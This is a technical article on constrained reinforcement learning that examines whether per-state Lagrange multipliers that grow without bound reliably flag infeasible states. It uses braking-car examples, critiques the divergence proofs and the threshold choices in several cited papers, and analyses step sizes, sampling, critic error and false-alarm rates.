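# Diverging State-Dependent Lagrange Multipliers as Detectors of Infeasible States

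## Infeasible states and a multiplier for every state

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible while keeping some measured quantity within a limit. In a small standard example, a car approaches a fixed obstacle. The state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v, and the action is how hard the car brakes. Gentle braking earns more reward than hard braking, and the constraint forbids a collision. Some states are infeasible, meaning that no policy can avoid a collision from them. Trying to make these states safe during training wastes effort and can worsen the policy's behaviour in other states, so it helps to identify them. One proposed method gives every state its own Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on the constraint, and identifies the infeasible states as those whose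 multipliers keep growing.

Suppose the brakes can take at most 5 m/s off the speed each second. A car braking that hard from speed v covers v²/(2·5) metres before it stands still, so it stops in time only if

v² ≤ 2·5·d.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) used this braking task to introduce the idea of a multiplier as a detector. The car needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s. If it is 7 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, it has not yet crashed, but it will under any policy. (A figure caption in the paper prints the inequality the wrong way round; the appendix has it right.)

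A state is feasible if at least one policy satisfies the constraint from there, and infeasible if none does. The feasible states make up the feasible set. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) calls it the largest feasible set, to distinguish it from the feasible set of a single policy. For example, a policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the obstacle is 11 m away, this policy crashes, but one that brakes harder could stop 1 m short of it. That state is in the largest feasible set but not in the feasible set of the first policy.

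Training changes a policy's own feasible set but not the largest feasible set, which depends on the brakes and the obstacle. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ran the braking task with a car that can decelerate at 10 m/s² and mapped the states that the policy kept safe during training. After 10 iterations that region was small, and after 10,000 it nearly filled the largest feasible set. A crash halfway through training could therefore mean that the policy had not learned enough or that no policy could have stopped the car in time from that state, and the crash alone does not show which.

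### One multiplier on an average

Most constrained reinforcement learning uses the constrained Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states and actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward and a cost at each step. The aim is to find a policy π that maximises J(π), the expected discounted sum of rewards, subject to C(π) ≤ b, where C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs and b is the limit. Both expectations are taken over all the starting states, so the limit applies to the average across them rather than to each state separately.

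The common way of solving this problem turns the constraint into a price. Training minimises

−J(π) + λ·(C(π) − b)

over policies, and raises or lowers the single number λ until the average cost comes down to the limit. Nothing in that expression refers to any particular state. If half the starting states lead to a cost of 0 and the other half to a cost of 20, the average is 10, and a limit of 10 is satisfied while half the states are at double the limit. The multiplier settles down and gives no hint of where the trouble is.

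Ma and colleagues saw something similar in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that look for goals among obstacles. At most 10 per cent of an agent's steps were allowed to be dangerous. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used algorithm with one multiplier, finished training on the simulated car task with an average of 9.8 per cent, just under the limit. But when they tested the trained networks, 47 of 100 episodes broke the limit. Some of the 47 will be due to chance, since an episode can break the limit even when the expected cost from its starting state is acceptable.

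The braking car shows this more directly. Ma and colleagues trained a policy with a single multiplier, using only starting states from which the car can physically stop. They then ran it from a grid of about 10,000 starting states, spaced 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s apart, and recorded the collisions. The region that the policy kept safe matched v² ≤ 2·5·d poorly. They used a very basic learning algorithm, so the average constraint may not be the only cause, but the objective did little to make the policy get the region right.

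Requiring safety from every state is stricter than requiring it on average. When all the starting states are feasible, a policy that meets the limit from each of them also meets it on average, but a policy can meet the limit on average and still exceed it from some states, as the 0-and-20 example shows.

### A penalty weight for each state

To state the stricter problem, let the constraint value g(s) be the constrained quantity starting from state s under the current policy, minus its limit. The constraint is satisfied at s when g(s) ≤ 0. The minimal violation δ(s) is the lowest value of g(s) that any policy can reach, so it does not depend on the current policy, and s is infeasible exactly when δ(s) > 0. For the car, let g be the number of metres by which it overshoots the obstacle (negative if it stops short). Full braking minimizes g, so δ = v²/10 − d. At 10 m/s, δ is +3 if the obstacle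 is 7 m away and −5 if it is 15 m away.

The natural problem is then to maximise the expected reward subject to g(s) ≤ 0 at every feasible starting state, with one multiplier λ(s) ≥ 0 for each of those constraints. It has an awkward feature. To write down the list of constraints one must already know which states are feasible, and for most systems nobody does. Ma and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues after them, get round this by applying the constraint to every starting state that training may draw:

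L(π, λ) = E[ −V(s) + λ(s)·g(s) ].

Here V(s) is the expected discounted reward from s, and E is the average over starting states. L is the Lagrangian of the state-by-state problem. Training adjusts the policy to make L small and the multipliers to make it large.

The whole detection idea depends on this change. An infeasible state has no constraint in the original problem, and therefore no multiplier. In L it has both, and no policy can satisfy the constraint.

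The multipliers move by dual ascent. After each change of policy, training updates

λ(s) ← max{0, λ(s) + β·g(s)},

where β is a small step size. A violated constraint pushes its multiplier up, a satisfied one lets it sink, and it never goes below zero. (With infinitely many states a table of multipliers is out of the question, so in practice a neural network takes the state and returns λ(s), with consequences of its own.)

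A simplified version of the car illustrates the rule. The car starts at 10 m/s, 20 m from the obstacle, and the policy picks one constant deceleration a, up to 5 m/s². The objective is to minimise a². The car stops after 50/a metres, so g = 50/a − 20. For a given λ, the deceleration that minimises a² + λ·g is the cube root of 25λ. At λ = 0.2, the car brakes at 1.7 m/s² and overshoots by about 9 m, so g is positive and λ rises. At λ = 2, it brakes at 3.7 m/s² and stops more than 6 m short, so g is negative and λ falls. λ stops changing only at 0.625, where the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops exactly at the obstacle.

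At that point the constraint is active, with g(s) = 0, and it keeps the policy from braking more gently and earning more reward. By contrast, a car already standing still 20 m away has 20 m of slack. Removing its constraint would change nothing, and dual ascent lowers its multiplier to zero. By complementary slackness, λ(s)·g(s) = 0 at the optimum for every feasible state, so the multiplier can be positive only where the constraint has no slack.

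Ma and colleagues take this rule from the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems. In a footnote, they assume strong duality, meaning that it makes no difference whether one optimises the policy or the multipliers first. This assumption holds for the one-number car but may well fail for a neural-network policy steering a robot, though they reply that the indicator still worked in their experiments. Even when strong duality holds, complementary slackness applies only to feasible states. It distinguishes an inactive constraint from an active one, but does not cover a state where g(s) can never come down to zero.

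### What "infeasible" depends on

So far the constraint has been "do not hit the obstacle", and physics has determined which states are infeasible. Feasibility also depends on how g(s) is constructed, so the same state of the same car can be feasible under one construction and infeasible under another. Yang and colleagues describe feasibility as a property of a state, constraint and policy together, and they trace failures to either a policy that is not yet trained enough or a badly designed constraint. Work on state-dependent multipliers uses three constructions.

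*Feasible Actor-Critic* puts a limit on the cost value function, the expected discounted sum of future costs from a state under a given policy. In Safety Gym the cost is 1 for a dangerous step and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.99. Ma and colleagues allow 10 per cent of steps to be dangerous and convert this into a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, assuming that dangerous steps are spread evenly over time. So g(s) is the cost value minus 10. This limit is lenient. An agent that spends its first ten steps in danger and none afterwards accumulates a discounted cost of 9.56, so its starting state counts as feasible. The car at 7 m would also count as feasible if a collision incurred a cost for only one step. The constraint rules out all violations only when the limit is zero.

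Yu and colleagues instead use the safety value function, which gives the worst constraint violation along the future trajectory from a state under a given policy. If h(s) measures the violation at one moment (for the car, h = −d), the safety value is the largest h on that trajectory. The limit is zero, so g(s) equals the safety value. In the braking examples, this is the overshoot in metres. A single violation makes the safety value positive, whatever happens afterwards. The safety value of a state is the larger of h now and the safety value of the next state, so an algorithm can learn it one step at a time, much as it learns ordinary reward values. Yu and colleagues define it for deterministic systems, where a policy and a starting state fix the whole trajectory. An infeasible state here is what most people would expect, a state from which a violation is bound to come sooner or later.

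The remaining construction looks only one step ahead. Control engineers often summarise danger in a safety index φ(s), a hand-designed function that is low in safe states and high in dangerous ones. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, require that the index after the next action, φ(s′), satisfy

φ(s′) < max{φ(s) − η, 0},

with η a small margin. In words, a low index must stay low and a high one must fall. The constraint value g(s) is the left side minus the right, and a state is infeasible when no available action meets the condition. That may mean the car is doomed. It may also mean that the index is a poor one.

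Two settings that Yang and colleagues tried in their braking task show how a poorly chosen index can make a safe state infeasible. Their car brakes at up to 10 m/s², moves in steps of 0.1 s, and has the index φ = 0.12 − dⁿ + k·v, with n and k chosen by the designer and the margin η set to zero. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 7.1 m from the obstacle, is in no real danger, because full braking stops it within 5.5 m. With n = 2 and k = 5, the index starts low, at −0.29. After one step of full braking, the car is at 6.1 m and 9 m/s, and the index rises to 7.91. Braking less would raise it further, so no action satisfies the condition and the state is infeasible. With n = 0.5 and k = 0.23, the same step takes the index from −0.24 to −0.28, and the state is feasible. Yang and colleagues point out that the setting n = 2, k = 5 breaks a known design rule that guarantees an admissible action wherever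 the index is low, and they report that the other setting reproduces the largest feasible set.

*Joint Synthesis* reports the same problem in simulation. In Safety Gym, agents kept breaking the one-step condition after their policies had converged, both with an index that contained only the distance to the obstacle and with a hand-tuned index that included speed. The distance-only index fails because, as with the car, braking changes the speed at once but the distance only afterwards, so the next action can't affect the index. When training adjusted the parameters of the index as well as the policy, violations fell to nearly none, about as few as with an index that earlier work had verified. In a setup like this, a diverging multiplier is good evidence that no action lowers the index, but it doesn't show whether the robot will collide.

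### The proposal

In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma and colleagues use complementary slackness to interpret the multipliers in feasible states. For infeasible states, they add a short corollary stating that dual ascent drives λ(s) to infinity if every policy violates the constraint at s. They combine these results in a table that they label approximate.

| Size of λ(s) | Constraint at s | Where s lies |
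|---|---|---|
| Zero | Inactive | Inside the feasible set |
| Finite, above zero | Active | On the boundary of the feasible set |
| Infinite | No policy can satisfy it | Outside the feasible set |

The multiplier is useful because g(s) alone cannot show that a state is infeasible. A positive g(s) shows that the current policy fails at s, but a better policy might succeed. The multiplier builds up over many updates, increasing the penalty for violating the constraint at s. If it never stops growing, this suggests that no policy can satisfy the constraint there.

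"Boundary" in the table's middle row is safest read as g(s) = 0 under the optimal policy, which is a weaker condition than δ(s) = 0. In the simplified braking problem, the car at 20 m has a multiplier of 0.625, so its constraint is active and the table places it on the boundary. But δ for that state is −10, which means the car could stop with ten metres to spare and is well inside the largest feasible set. The policy uses all the available room because the objective favours gentle braking. The same calculation gives a multiplier of 2.56 at 12.5 m and 5 at 10 m, where only full braking satisfies the constraint and any multiplier of 5 or more satisfies the optimality conditions. Feasible states can therefore have multipliers of quite different sizes, and a detector has to distinguish the large ones from the infinite multipliers of infeasible states.

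Because no multiplier can reach infinity during training, Ma and colleagues use a heuristic threshold, T, and count a state as infeasible if its multiplier exceeds T. Many implementations also need a cap on the multipliers, λ_max, because a few multipliers growing toward infinity would make the whole Lagrangian diverge. Yu and colleagues introduce a cap for this reason. The cap must be larger than the multiplier of any feasible state, as *Joint Synthesis* states explicitly, and T must be below the cap for the test to flag any state.

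## Why the multiplier of an infeasible state grows without bound

In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma and colleagues prove that the multiplier λ(s) of an infeasible state goes to infinity. Every policy violates the constraint at such a state, so g(s) is above zero at every update, and each dual ascent step raises λ(s).

The last step does not follow. An increasing sequence can have a finite limit, as the partial sums of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … do. This can happen in the simplified braking problem, where the car minimises the square of its deceleration a and overshoots by g = 50/a − d metres. Suppose the car is exactly 10 m from the obstacle and its brakes can produce any deceleration below 5 m/s², but not 5 m/s² itself. Every policy then overshoots at least slightly, so the state is infeasible by the paper's definition. As λ approaches 5, the best deceleration approaches 5 m/s² and the overshoot approaches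 zero. With a small step size, λ rises at every update and converges to 5.

What the proof needs is a violation that stays a fixed distance above zero. If δ(s) > 0, then g(s) ≥ δ(s) under every policy, and after k updates with a constant step size

λₖ(s) ≥ λ₀(s) + k·β·δ(s).

The right side grows without bound, so λ(s) does too. This lower bound holds regardless of how, or whether, the policy learns.

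If every policy violates the constraint from a state, then usually δ(s) > 0. Yu and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, so some policy attains the lowest violation, and δ(s) > 0 at every infeasible state. The one-step safety index allows an exception because its condition is a strict inequality. If the best available action only ties with the limit, the state counts as infeasible but g(s) is zero, so the multiplier does not grow.

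For the car at 7 m with ordinary brakes, δ = 3. At λ = 0.2 the policy brakes gently and overshoots by about 22 m, so with β = 0.01 the next update adds 0.22 to λ. At λ = 2 the overshoot is 6.6 m and the update adds 0.066. From λ = 5 onwards the car brakes as hard as it can, so the overshoot stays at 3 m and every later update adds 0.03. The same happens in general if the policy step actually minimises −V(s) + λ(s)·g(s). As λ(s) grows, the reward matters less and less, so g(s) falls towards δ(s) and the growth per update falls towards β·δ(s). A car 3 cm too close is as certain to violate the constraint as one 3 m too close, but its multiplier eventually grows a hundred times more slowly.

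The argument so far applies to a table with one entry per state. The proof in *Feasible Actor-Critic* instead uses the gradient with respect to the weights of the multiplier network. That gradient is g(s) times the derivative of λ(s) with respect to the weights. It is a vector, so it cannot be "greater than 0" in the way the proof requires; only the factor g(s) can. A small enough plain gradient step on the sample s still raises λ(s) if the derivative isn't zero, but steps taken for other states change the same weights and may lower it again.

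### Smaller steps and rarer visits

Convergence proofs for these algorithms let the step size shrink, which could keep the multiplier of an infeasible state bounded. If βₖ = 0.01·0.9ᵏ, the step sizes sum to 0.1, so the multiplier for a car that always overshoots by 3 m rises by only 0.3 in total. The multiplier grows without bound if the step sizes have an infinite sum.

Yu and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues in *Joint Synthesis*, assume that the step sizes have an infinite sum and that their squares have a finite sum. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, gives the same two conditions. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, λ(s) can move arbitrarily far. The finite sum of squares keeps the accumulated effect of random errors in g(s) finite, as long as those errors average out to zero and have bounded variance, so noise cannot cancel the growth.

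The growth can be very slow, though. With βₖ = 1/k, which meets both conditions, the multiplier for the car at 7 m grows by at least 22 in a thousand updates and at least 43 in a million. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, the learning rate of the multiplier network falls linearly from 5·10⁻⁵ to 5·10⁻⁶. If the multipliers were stored in a table instead, plain gradient steps at those rates would raise a state's multiplier by about 27.5 times its violation over a million updates, assuming the violation stayed constant.

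The optimisers used in the papers also change the growth rate. *Feasible Actor-Critic* uses Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the speed of growth in a trained network is a poor guide to δ(s). *Joint Synthesis* scales any gradient with norm above 1 down to norm 1. In a one-state table, each update then adds β·min{g(s), 1}, so the multiplier for the car at 7 m grows by β per update instead of 3β, but still without limit.

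Sampling slows the multiplier's growth further. L is an average over starting states, so an expected gradient step moves λ(s) in proportion to the probability p(s) of drawing s, and the guaranteed growth per step is β·p(s)·δ(s). With 10,000 equally likely states, β = 0.01 and δ = 3, λ(s) is guaranteed to rise by only 3 over a million updates. Ma and colleagues include the factor p(s) in an appendix, where they multiply every constraint by the probability of its starting state to show that the weighted and unweighted problems have the same feasible policies.

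In practice, the updates use states the agent has visited, which are stored in a replay buffer. If the agent learns to avoid an infeasible state, that state may drop out of the buffer, and its multiplier is then no longer updated directly. The divergence argument is stronger for starting states, because the agent keeps returning to them throughout training.

### The dual problem has no maximum

The same fact has a second derivation that doesn't follow individual updates. For fixed multipliers, let D(λ) be the smallest value of L that any policy can reach. Maximising D over the multipliers is the dual problem, and dual ascent is an attempt to climb D. Now let s be an infeasible starting state with probability p, and set every multiplier except λ(s) to zero. If no policy can collect more reward than V_max, then

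D(λ) ≥ −V_max + λ(s)·p·δ(s).

Raising λ(s) raises the right side without limit, so D has no finite maximum. (Numerical optimisers use directions of this kind as certificates that a problem has no solution.)

Neither derivation needs convexity or strong duality. In the opposite direction, an unbounded dual implies that no single policy satisfies every constraint in L, and this doesn't need them either. If a policy did satisfy every constraint, each term λ(s)·g(s) would be zero or negative under it, so D could never exceed minus that policy's expected reward.

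The dual bound is a sounder reason for this growth than the one the papers give, which is the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. A constrained optimum satisfies these conditions under suitable assumptions, but they include satisfying the constraint. No policy does that at an infeasible state, so there is no KKT point there and therefore no KKT multiplier that could be infinite. *Joint Synthesis* presents the infinite multiplier as a consequence of the KKT conditions, and *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on planning for automated driving, repeats the zero-finite-infinite table on the same grounds.

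Feasible states need more care, since a bounded D is no guarantee that the multiplier stays finite. Some slack in the constraint helps. Suppose that at one state some policy achieves g = −m, with m > 0, and collects reward V₀. If the policy step exactly minimises −V + λ·g, the chosen policy does at least as well as this one, which gives

λ·g ≤ (V_max − V₀) − λ·m.

Once λ exceeds (V_max − V₀)/m, the right side is negative, so g is negative and the next update lowers λ. For the car at 20 m, full braking has a cost of 25 and leaves 10 m of slack, so this threshold is 2.5. The multiplier settles lower, at 0.625. At 10 m there is no slack and the argument gives no bound, which is consistent with the earlier finding that any multiplier of 5 or more is optimal there.

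This argument doesn't use convexity either. Suppose the car at 20 m has only two braking settings, 2 and 5 m/s². The gentle one has an objective value of 4 and overshoots by 5 m, and the hard one has an objective value of 25 and stops 10 m short. Their Lagrangians are equal at λ = 1.4. Dual ascent keeps λ near that value while the policy switches between the settings, choosing the gentle one in about two updates out of three. The multiplier stays finite, as it should for a feasible state, but g is never zero, so complementary slackness fails. If training stops when the policy has chosen the gentle setting, the car crashes.

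Convexity gives convergence to a good policy. For a theorem comparing rewards, Ma and colleagues assume convexity, a strictly safe policy for each state and a policy with "infinite fitting power", meaning that it can choose its behaviour in each state independently. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes convexity to prove that its multipliers converge. The assumption is usually justified by describing a policy by how often it visits each state and action, since rewards and costs are linear in those frequencies. Zhang and colleagues write that this is hard to extend to state-by-state constraints. One obstacle is that each starting state has its own set of frequencies, and averaging two policies' frequencies may require different behaviour in the same later state depending on where the agent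 began.

Their proof also starts from an optimal dual solution and shows that no update moves the multipliers further from it. No such solution exists when an infeasible state has positive probability of being the starting state, so the theorem covers only problems without such a state. Their method adds a quadratic penalty with weight ρ, which is also the multiplier's step size. They conclude from the update rule that the violation equals the change in λ(s) divided by ρ, so a larger ρ should reduce it. But at an infeasible state the violation cannot fall below δ(s), so a larger ρ makes the multiplier grow faster instead.

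Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem allows infeasible starting states only because it confines the multiplier's parameters to a bounded set and caps the multiplier's value, so it covers an algorithm in which the multiplier cannot diverge.

### One policy for all feasible states

An infeasible state's multiplier diverges regardless of the other states, but a feasible state's multiplier might depend on them. Training produces a single policy, and the policy that is safe from s may differ from the one that is safe from s′. If no single policy could satisfy both constraints, one of the two states would keep violating its constraint even though both are feasible, and that alone might make the dual unbounded.

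This cannot happen if the policy can choose any action in every state. For the one-step safety index, each constraint concerns one state and one action, so the choice in one state doesn't affect the constraint in another. For the cost value function, it follows from a standard result about Markov decision processes that, under the usual conditions, one policy minimises the expected discounted cost from every state at once. If any policy meets the limit from s, this one does too.

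The safety value function takes a line or two more. Write V*(s) for the lowest safety value that any policy can reach from s. Yu and colleagues take from earlier work the equation

V*(s) = max{h(s), minimum over actions of V*(s′)},

where s′ is the next state. In every state, choose an action with the lowest V*(s′). By the equation, V* never rises from one step to the next, and h never exceeds V*. So the worst violation on the whole trajectory is at most V* of its first state, and this holds for every first state. The policy is as safe as possible everywhere.

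In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) define the feasible set as the states that a policy minimising the cost value keeps free of violations. Yu and colleagues prove that any policy satisfying all the constraints keeps the largest feasible set safe, provided the starting states cover that set. However, they assume that their network can represent such a policy, and a network with shared weights may be unable to act as safely as possible in every state. They call this assumption "strict feasibility", although its inequality is not strict and so provides no slack.

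The safest policy is usually a poor one to deploy. It brakes fully at 20 m, where half as much braking would be enough. It serves here only to show that the safety constraints do not conflict with one another.

### The loss that trains the policy

So far the policy step has minimised L, but *Feasible Actor-Critic* doesn't quite do this. In L, a starting state's multiplier weights all the costs that follow, including those that depend on actions many steps later. If half the discounted visits to a later state come from starts with multiplier 0 and half from starts with multiplier 100, the effective penalty on cost in that later state is 50. Ma and colleagues instead train the policy on states drawn from the replay buffer, weighting the cost in each by that state's own multiplier. They present this loss as an expansion of L, but it is a different objective.

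The difference doesn't matter for an infeasible state, because g(s) ≥ δ(s) however the policy was trained, but it can matter for a feasible one. A Safety Gym robot might start inside a hazard and need five dangerous steps to get out. It then reaches a fork, where it can take a rewarding shortcut through eight more dangerous steps or a detour with none. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 10, the starting state has a cost value of 12.2 if the robot takes the shortcut and 4.9 if it takes the detour, so the state is feasible. But at the fork, the shortcut's cost value is only 7.7, which is within the limit, so the fork's multiplier falls to zero and the policy takes the shortcut. The multiplier at the start keeps growing, but the loss doesn't apply it to the choice at the fork. Under L itself, the growing multiplier would eventually force the detour.

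This failure can occur only when the limit is above zero. When the limit is zero, or the constraint uses the safety value, any later action that makes the starting state unsafe also violates the constraint in the state where the agent takes it, so that state's multiplier rises. The Safety Gym experiments in *Feasible Actor-Critic* use a limit above zero, but they were not designed to isolate this effect, so how often it occurs there is an open question.

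### Feasible states with growing multipliers

The robot at the fork is one case of a more general weakness, which is that dual ascent updates the multiplier using g(s) under the current policy and never uses δ(s). Suppose learning gets stuck at a deceleration of 2 m/s². The car at 20 m then overshoots by 5 m, and its multiplier rises by 5β at every update. A car 5 m from the obstacle also overshoots by 5 m when braking as hard as it can. The two multipliers grow at the same rate, even though the first car could stop in half the available distance and the second cannot avoid the obstacle.

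Updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy reduces the problem because it gives the policy time to respond to each penalty. The 2024 survey also suggests that if training ever found a policy that made a state feasible, λ(s) "will capture that information". This seems too strong, because λ(s) is a running total with a floor at zero. If a policy satisfies the constraint when λ(s) is already zero, λ(s) stays at zero, so it holds no record of that success if later training ruins the policy.

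A slow multiplier also does not guarantee that the policy finds the safe behaviour. Yu and colleagues' proof assumes that the policy has settled at a local minimum of its loss before the multiplier moves, but that minimum can be unsafe. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) uses the kind of condition that would suffice in its proof for a single multiplier, namely that the violation falls at each policy update once the multiplier is above a certain level. The multiplier cannot fall while the constraint is violated, but under this condition the policy satisfies the constraint before the multiplier climbs far. A policy stuck at 2 m/s² does not meet the condition because its violation stops falling.

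To limit early growth, Ma and colleagues wait until the cost value is near its limit before updating the multiplier network, and then update it once for every three policy updates. However, its learning rate is higher than the policy's, and the gap widens during training. If speed is crudely measured as learning rate times update frequency, the multiplier starts nearly 50% slower than the policy but ends up faster.

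The choice of constraint also affects how easily a policy learns to be safe. Ganai and colleagues criticise the safety value for giving a weak training signal, because it doesn't change when the policy reduces any violation other than the worst one. If becoming safe requires several such reductions, training may not find them, and the multipliers of feasible states keep rising in the meantime.

Another difficulty arises when the constraint value can never be negative. Zhang and colleagues limit the discounted sum of non-negative costs to zero, so a correct update can never lower λ(s), and any increase caused by a bad early policy remains. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point about a single multiplier on violations clipped at zero, and *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form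 MARL* (2025) reports that Lagrangian training is unstable when the permitted violation is zero.

In this setting, a feasible state's multiplier can diverge even with a perfect policy step. Suppose the penalty for the car at 20 m is the square of its overshoot, and zero if it stops in time. A very small overshoot then adds almost no penalty, so the best policy for any finite λ still overshoots slightly. With β = 0.01, the multiplier is about 14 after a million updates, when the overshoot has fallen to 2 cm, and doubling the multiplier takes eight times as many updates. No finite λ maximises the dual, although the dual is bounded. If the penalty is the overshoot itself, the multiplier stops growing once it reaches 0.625 or a little more. In the squared case, the growth per update slows towards zero, whereas at an infeasible state it never falls below β·δ(s), but telling the two apart would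 take a long run and an accurate record of the multiplier.

Even with a good policy, training may measure g(s) incorrectly, because a network called a critic estimates it. If the estimate is too high by a constant amount e, dual ascent behaves as though the minimal violation were δ(s) + e. An error of +6 m makes the car at 15 m, which has 5 m to spare, look infeasible, and its multiplier diverges. An error of −4 m makes the infeasible car at 7 m look feasible, and its multiplier does not diverge, so the corollary depends on an accurate critic. Zhang and colleagues train two cost critics and use the larger estimate to avoid underestimating risk. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, this raises the estimate by 0.56 standard deviations on average, which should mean fewer missed infeasible states and more false alarms.

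Yu and colleagues' critic errs the other way. To make it converge, they train it on a discounted form of the safety value,

(1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), the value of the next state},

which mixes some of the present distance into the forecast. Take the car at 10 m/s with steps of 0.1 s, full braking at 5 m/s² and γ = 0.99. Working backwards from the point where it stops, the discounted value comes to 9.3 − d, where the true one is 10 − d. A car between 9.3 and 10 m from the obstacle is bound to hit it, yet even a perfectly trained critic of this form gives a negative value, and dual ascent lowers the multiplier to zero. The gap closes as γ approaches 1.

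## Turning multiplier size into a yes-or-no test

The multiplier of an infeasible state eventually passes any threshold T, but training stops after finitely many updates. The detector therefore misses infeasible states whose multipliers have not yet passed T if T is too high, and it declares feasible states infeasible if T is too low.

### A one-step example

Both errors are easy to calculate in a one-step version of the braking problem. The state s is the braking the car needs, as a fraction of what its brakes can deliver. The action a is the braking it applies, up to 1. The constraint value is g = s − a, so states up to s = 1 are feasible, and beyond that the minimal violation is s − 1. The objective is to minimise the effort a². Multipliers start at zero, the step size β is 0.1, and the policy step minimises a² + λ·(s − a) exactly.

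For a given λ, the best braking is λ/2, or 1 once λ exceeds 2. At a feasible state, λ rises until λ/2 = s and settles at 2s. No feasible state has a final multiplier above 2, so any threshold of 2 or more avoids false alarms. At s = 1.5, λ passes 2 after 22 updates, then grows by 0.05 per update and passes 10 after 182 updates. At s = 1.01, it grows by only 0.001 per update, so it takes about 1,100 updates to pass 3 and about 8,100 to pass 10. With a threshold of T = 10 and 10,000 updates, the detector misses the infeasible states between s = 1 and about s = 1.008 and classifies all others correctly.

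This result depends on how the objective measures effort. Suppose the effort is −log(1 − a) instead, which is close to a for gentle braking but grows without limit as the braking approaches its maximum. The brakes have not changed, so states below s = 1 are still feasible. But the best braking is now 1 − 1/λ (or zero while λ is below 1), and the multiplier of a feasible state settles at 1/(1 − s), which is 2 at s = 0.5 and 100 at s = 0.99.

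| Effort | s | Feasible? | λ(s) in the long run | Updates until λ(s) passes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 0.99 | Yes | 1.98 | Never |
| a² | 1.01 | No | Infinite | About 8,100 |
| a² | 1.5 | No | Infinite | About 180 |
| −log(1 − a) | 0.99 | Yes | 100 | About 540 |
| −log(1 − a) | 1.01 | No | Infinite | About 470 |

With the logarithmic effort and T = 10, a detector that stopped after 500 updates would classify both s = 0.99 and s = 1.01 correctly. It would miss the infeasible state if it stopped 70 updates earlier, and raise a false alarm for the feasible one if it stopped 70 updates later. Measuring the multiplier's growth instead of its size helps little at this stage, because when λ is 10, the next update adds 0.009 at s = 0.99 and 0.011 at s = 1.01.

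A threshold of 100 removes the false alarm at s = 0.99, but the multiplier at s = 1.01 takes about 31,000 updates to exceed it. That threshold still gives a false alarm at s = 0.999, where the multiplier tends to 1,000. In this version of the problem, no finite threshold avoids false alarms at every feasible state.

### How large a feasible state's multiplier can be

The two versions differ because the multiplier at a feasible state settles at a value, λ*(s), equal to the rate at which the best achievable objective worsens as the constraint tightens. A car that needs braking s uses an effort of s² in the first version, so λ*(s) is the derivative, 2s. In the second version the effort is −log(1 − s), so λ*(s) is 1/(1 − s). A feasible state therefore has a large multiplier when a little more safety requires giving up a lot of reward. This often happens near the edge of the feasible set, but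 in the a² version the multiplier stays low right up to the edge.

A safety margin puts a limit on the price. Suppose that some policy satisfies the constraint at s with room to spare, so that g = −m with m > 0, and collects reward V₀. (The existence of such a policy is called Slater's condition.) Let V* be the highest reward that any policy can collect from s while satisfying the constraint. Under strong duality, −V* is the lowest value that −V + λ*(s)·g takes over all policies. The policy with the margin cannot do better than that, so

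−V* ≤ −V₀ − λ*(s)·m,

which rearranges to

λ*(s) ≤ (V* − V₀)/m.

At s = 0.8 with effort a², full braking leaves a margin of 0.2 and requires an effort of 1, while the best safe policy requires 0.64. Dividing the extra effort by the margin gives a bound of 0.36/0.2 = 1.8, and the true multiplier is 1.6. With the logarithmic effort at s = 0.99, braking at 0.995 gives a bound of about 139, and the true multiplier is 100.

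The bound holds without strong duality if we replace V* with V_max, the highest reward of any policy, safe or not. The bound then equals the level above which, as shown earlier, dual ascent pushes a feasible state's multiplier down. This looser version allows a multiplier of up to 5 at s = 0.8 with effort a², because a car that ignores the constraint uses no effort.

Ma and colleagues assume Slater's condition at every state in their theorem comparing rewards, but they use it only to obtain strong duality and do not derive a threshold from it. One follows directly. If the rewards of any two policies from the same state differ by at most R, then T = R/m gives no false alarm at any state with a margin of at least m, once the multipliers have settled. An infeasible state's multiplier grows by at least β·δ(s) per update, so it passes this threshold within about

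R/(β·m·δ(s))

updates. Greater precision is therefore expensive. To halve both the margin and the violation that the detector can resolve, training may need four times as many updates. The logarithmic example follows the same pattern, although its effort has no upper limit. Separating s = 0.99 from s = 1.01 takes about 31,000 updates, and separating 0.995 from 1.005 takes about 123,000.

All of this assumes that the policy can choose its action in each state independently. When it can't, the bound limits only a weighted average of the states' multipliers. For example, if 99 of 100 equally likely states need no braking and one needs 0.8, a crude policy that brakes equally hard in all of them must brake at 0.8 everywhere. The multiplier of that one state then has to balance the braking effort in all 100. It settles at 160 instead of 1.6, although the state is feasible and full braking would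 leave a margin of 0.2. A neural network is far more flexible, but a rare state that requires unusual behaviour could have a large finite multiplier for the same reason.

### The threshold of 2

Ma and colleagues set their threshold from gradients instead of margins. At an optimum, a small change in the policy's parameters cannot improve the Lagrangian, so the gradient of the reward and λ(s) times the gradient of the constraint must balance. If only one state mattered, this would give

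λ(s) = ‖gradient of V(s)‖ / ‖gradient of g(s)‖.

They set T to the ratio of the two gradients' average sizes. In their Safety Gym tasks this gave a threshold of 2, which they applied to the multipliers in individual episodes. They leave a more careful design to future work, and do not report the two averages or when during training they measured them.

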